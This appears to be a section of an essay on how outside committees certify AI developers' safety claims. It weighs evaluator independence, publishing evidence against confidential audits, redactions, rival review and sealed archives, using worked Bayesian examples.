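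Outsiders can't easily tell from two committees' certificates whether the committees are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the content of reports is not enough in general to establish independence, because identical reports may come from separate evidence and very different ones from a single source. Bara also had AI agents write reports on invented documents, then combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the estimate's range of likely values contained the truth 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, the range became far too narrow and contained the truth only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the agents had 16 separate sources.

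In Bara's experiment, software that grouped similar reports responded to their wording and hardly at all to whether they shared a source. So a second certificate that merely uses different words adds little evidence. The certificate should state who drew the sample, which automated grader the committee used, and who ran the model. A second committee that reruns the test with its own prompts and grader provides stronger evidence than one that rereads the same 112 transcripts.

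If a developer can hide refusals to certify, independent committees give it more chances to find one that errs in its favour, because they make different mistakes. A second committee therefore helps only if both have to publish their decisions.

### Publish the evidence or certify it?

All these calculations assume that readers can't see the evidence. Some people in the field think it is a mistake to accept this, and that evaluators should mainly try to get more evidence published.

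Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to audit, and wants outside investigators to produce better evidence first and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then learn from each other. A competitor can't learn how to build a monitoring system from a certificate that another developer's system works, and Cotra finds even the reports companies publish now too vague to copy from. Public documents are the main way safety researchers at competing companies learn about each other's work, because private exchanges are socially and legally difficult.

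Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They might prefer stricter standards, because a catastrophe could harm them and they have much less to gain from moving fast. Publication would let everyone judge the evaluators too. If a friendly evaluator did a poor job, readers could tell from its methods and data, but not from its verdict alone.

Publication removes one large source of doubt, because readers no longer have to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra accepts that they still have to trust it not to invent or hide data, and admits that in practice they can't avoid relying on its judgement entirely. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack, for example, explained its methods in an appendix but didn't include the prompts or code.

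Brundage and colleagues agree that outsiders know too little, but argue that transparency alone can't fix this, because much of the evidence has to stay confidential and most people couldn't interpret it. An insurer deciding whether to cover a hospital's AI system would rather have a competent person read 400 transcripts and report whether the developer's claim is true than receive the transcripts itself. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict conditions, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different.

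Their argument is strongest where the developer chooses what to publish. Readers of a thousand published transcripts can't tell that the developer left out another hundred. Someone with access to the computing logs might notice, but they would have to see things that the company can't safely release. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report. The Illinois audit law similarly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs, supported the bill.

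The two positions are closer than they sound. Cotra accepts redactions for intellectual property, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. They disagree most about what should happen when a detail is both a trade secret and important evidence of risk, which seems to be common. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies, who said the overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

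Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators editorial independence in September 2026, but two of Reuters' sources said that until at least October 5 the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A new firm's favourable report is therefore weak evidence, because the reader can't rule out that Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one.

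By Bayes' rule, a certificate is evidence only to the extent that the committee would have published something different if the claim were false. Access alone doesn't meet this condition, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says in its title. A committee with full access to the company could still be unable to publish a refusal, or it could examine the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. The Hugging Face incident arose well before the model was finished, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

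*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. It finds that people often cite GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about AI's general ability to reason. Anyone can check for this kind of mismatch if the developer publishes the claim and a description of the test, even if the transcripts stay confidential.

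Cotra has the better argument for everything that a developer can publish without helping criminals or exposing users. Open evidence lets readers correct a committee's bad judgement, which a certificate can't do. But publication doesn't reveal whether a developer has doctored or left out files, and a weapons recipe can't be published safely. Somebody has to check these in private. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by a company, so confidential certification is currently weakest against deception, where it is most needed.

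### Testing the compromises

Publishing the numbers without the transcripts is the easiest compromise. For the invented manipulation test, these would include the sample size, the graders' agreement and the 9% result the committee got with other prompts. Readers could then check the arithmetic and the sampling error. If this let them catch most of the honest mistakes, so that only 2% of false claims slipped through instead of 10%, a reader who put the chance of capture at 20% would end up 82% confident in the claim instead of 77%. The gain is small because the numbers may still come from doctored files.

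Totals from the committee's public register would also let readers see whether it ever refuses anyone. These totals would be more useful if evaluators reported them in the same way. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), sets out general reporting principles, partly to help people compare results.

Describing redactions helps if readers also know why a developer makes them. Suppose a developer removes 60% of damaging passages and 30% of reassuring ones. A redaction is then twice as likely to be hiding bad news, and a certificate from a committee known to be honest brings the reader's confidence to 83% instead of 90%. If the developer removed both kinds equally often, the redaction wouldn't change the reader's confidence. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose when the company has made large cuts. But the size of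 a cut is a poor guide to its importance, since removing "9%" from the invented certificate would delete its most important finding by taking out two characters.

If a developer withholds evidence for two years and releases a new model every two months, about twelve more models will have come out by the time the public sees the evidence, too late to affect the decision. Delayed publication is useful today mainly as a deterrent. If the prospect of exposure halved the chance of capture from 20% to 10%, readers could raise their confidence to 83% immediately. The deterrent works only if publication is automatic, because a developer with something to hide would ask for an extension.

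The same arithmetic applies to rival reviewers. Suppose a competitor would certify only 60% of true claims, out of spite or caution, but also only 2% of false ones. Its certificate would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 97%. Its refusal should lower that confidence from 50% to 29%, compared with 5% after a neutral committee's refusal. Competitors could also agree to review each other leniently, since each will want a certificate in return. Even a 10% chance of such an agreement would reduce the 97% to 84%.

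The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two rivals came close to trying a version of this. Confidential files would be harder to share than access to a model. Reuters reports that companies, worried about secrets reaching their competitors, have discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at two companies at once. Independent evaluators who publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes, would provide part of the benefit of a rival's review without showing a rival the files.

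Sealed archives can add the most to a certificate's credibility, provided somebody opens them. Suppose 30% of the claims that developers submit are false. A captured committee certifies every claim, so about 30% of its certificates are wrong, compared with about 4% of an honest committee's. A second group then opens ten certified cases at random, rereads them carefully and finds no errors. The chance of this is about 3% if the committee is captured and 64% if it is honest. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of capture should now put it at about 1%, and the committee's next certificate is worth almost the full 90% again.

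This works even for material that must stay secret forever, because the public needs to learn only how many cases the second group opened and what it found. But rereading can't expose a developer that doctored the files before the committee saw them, because the archive would preserve the doctored version. The archive should also include a working copy of the model, so the second group can rerun some of the tests.
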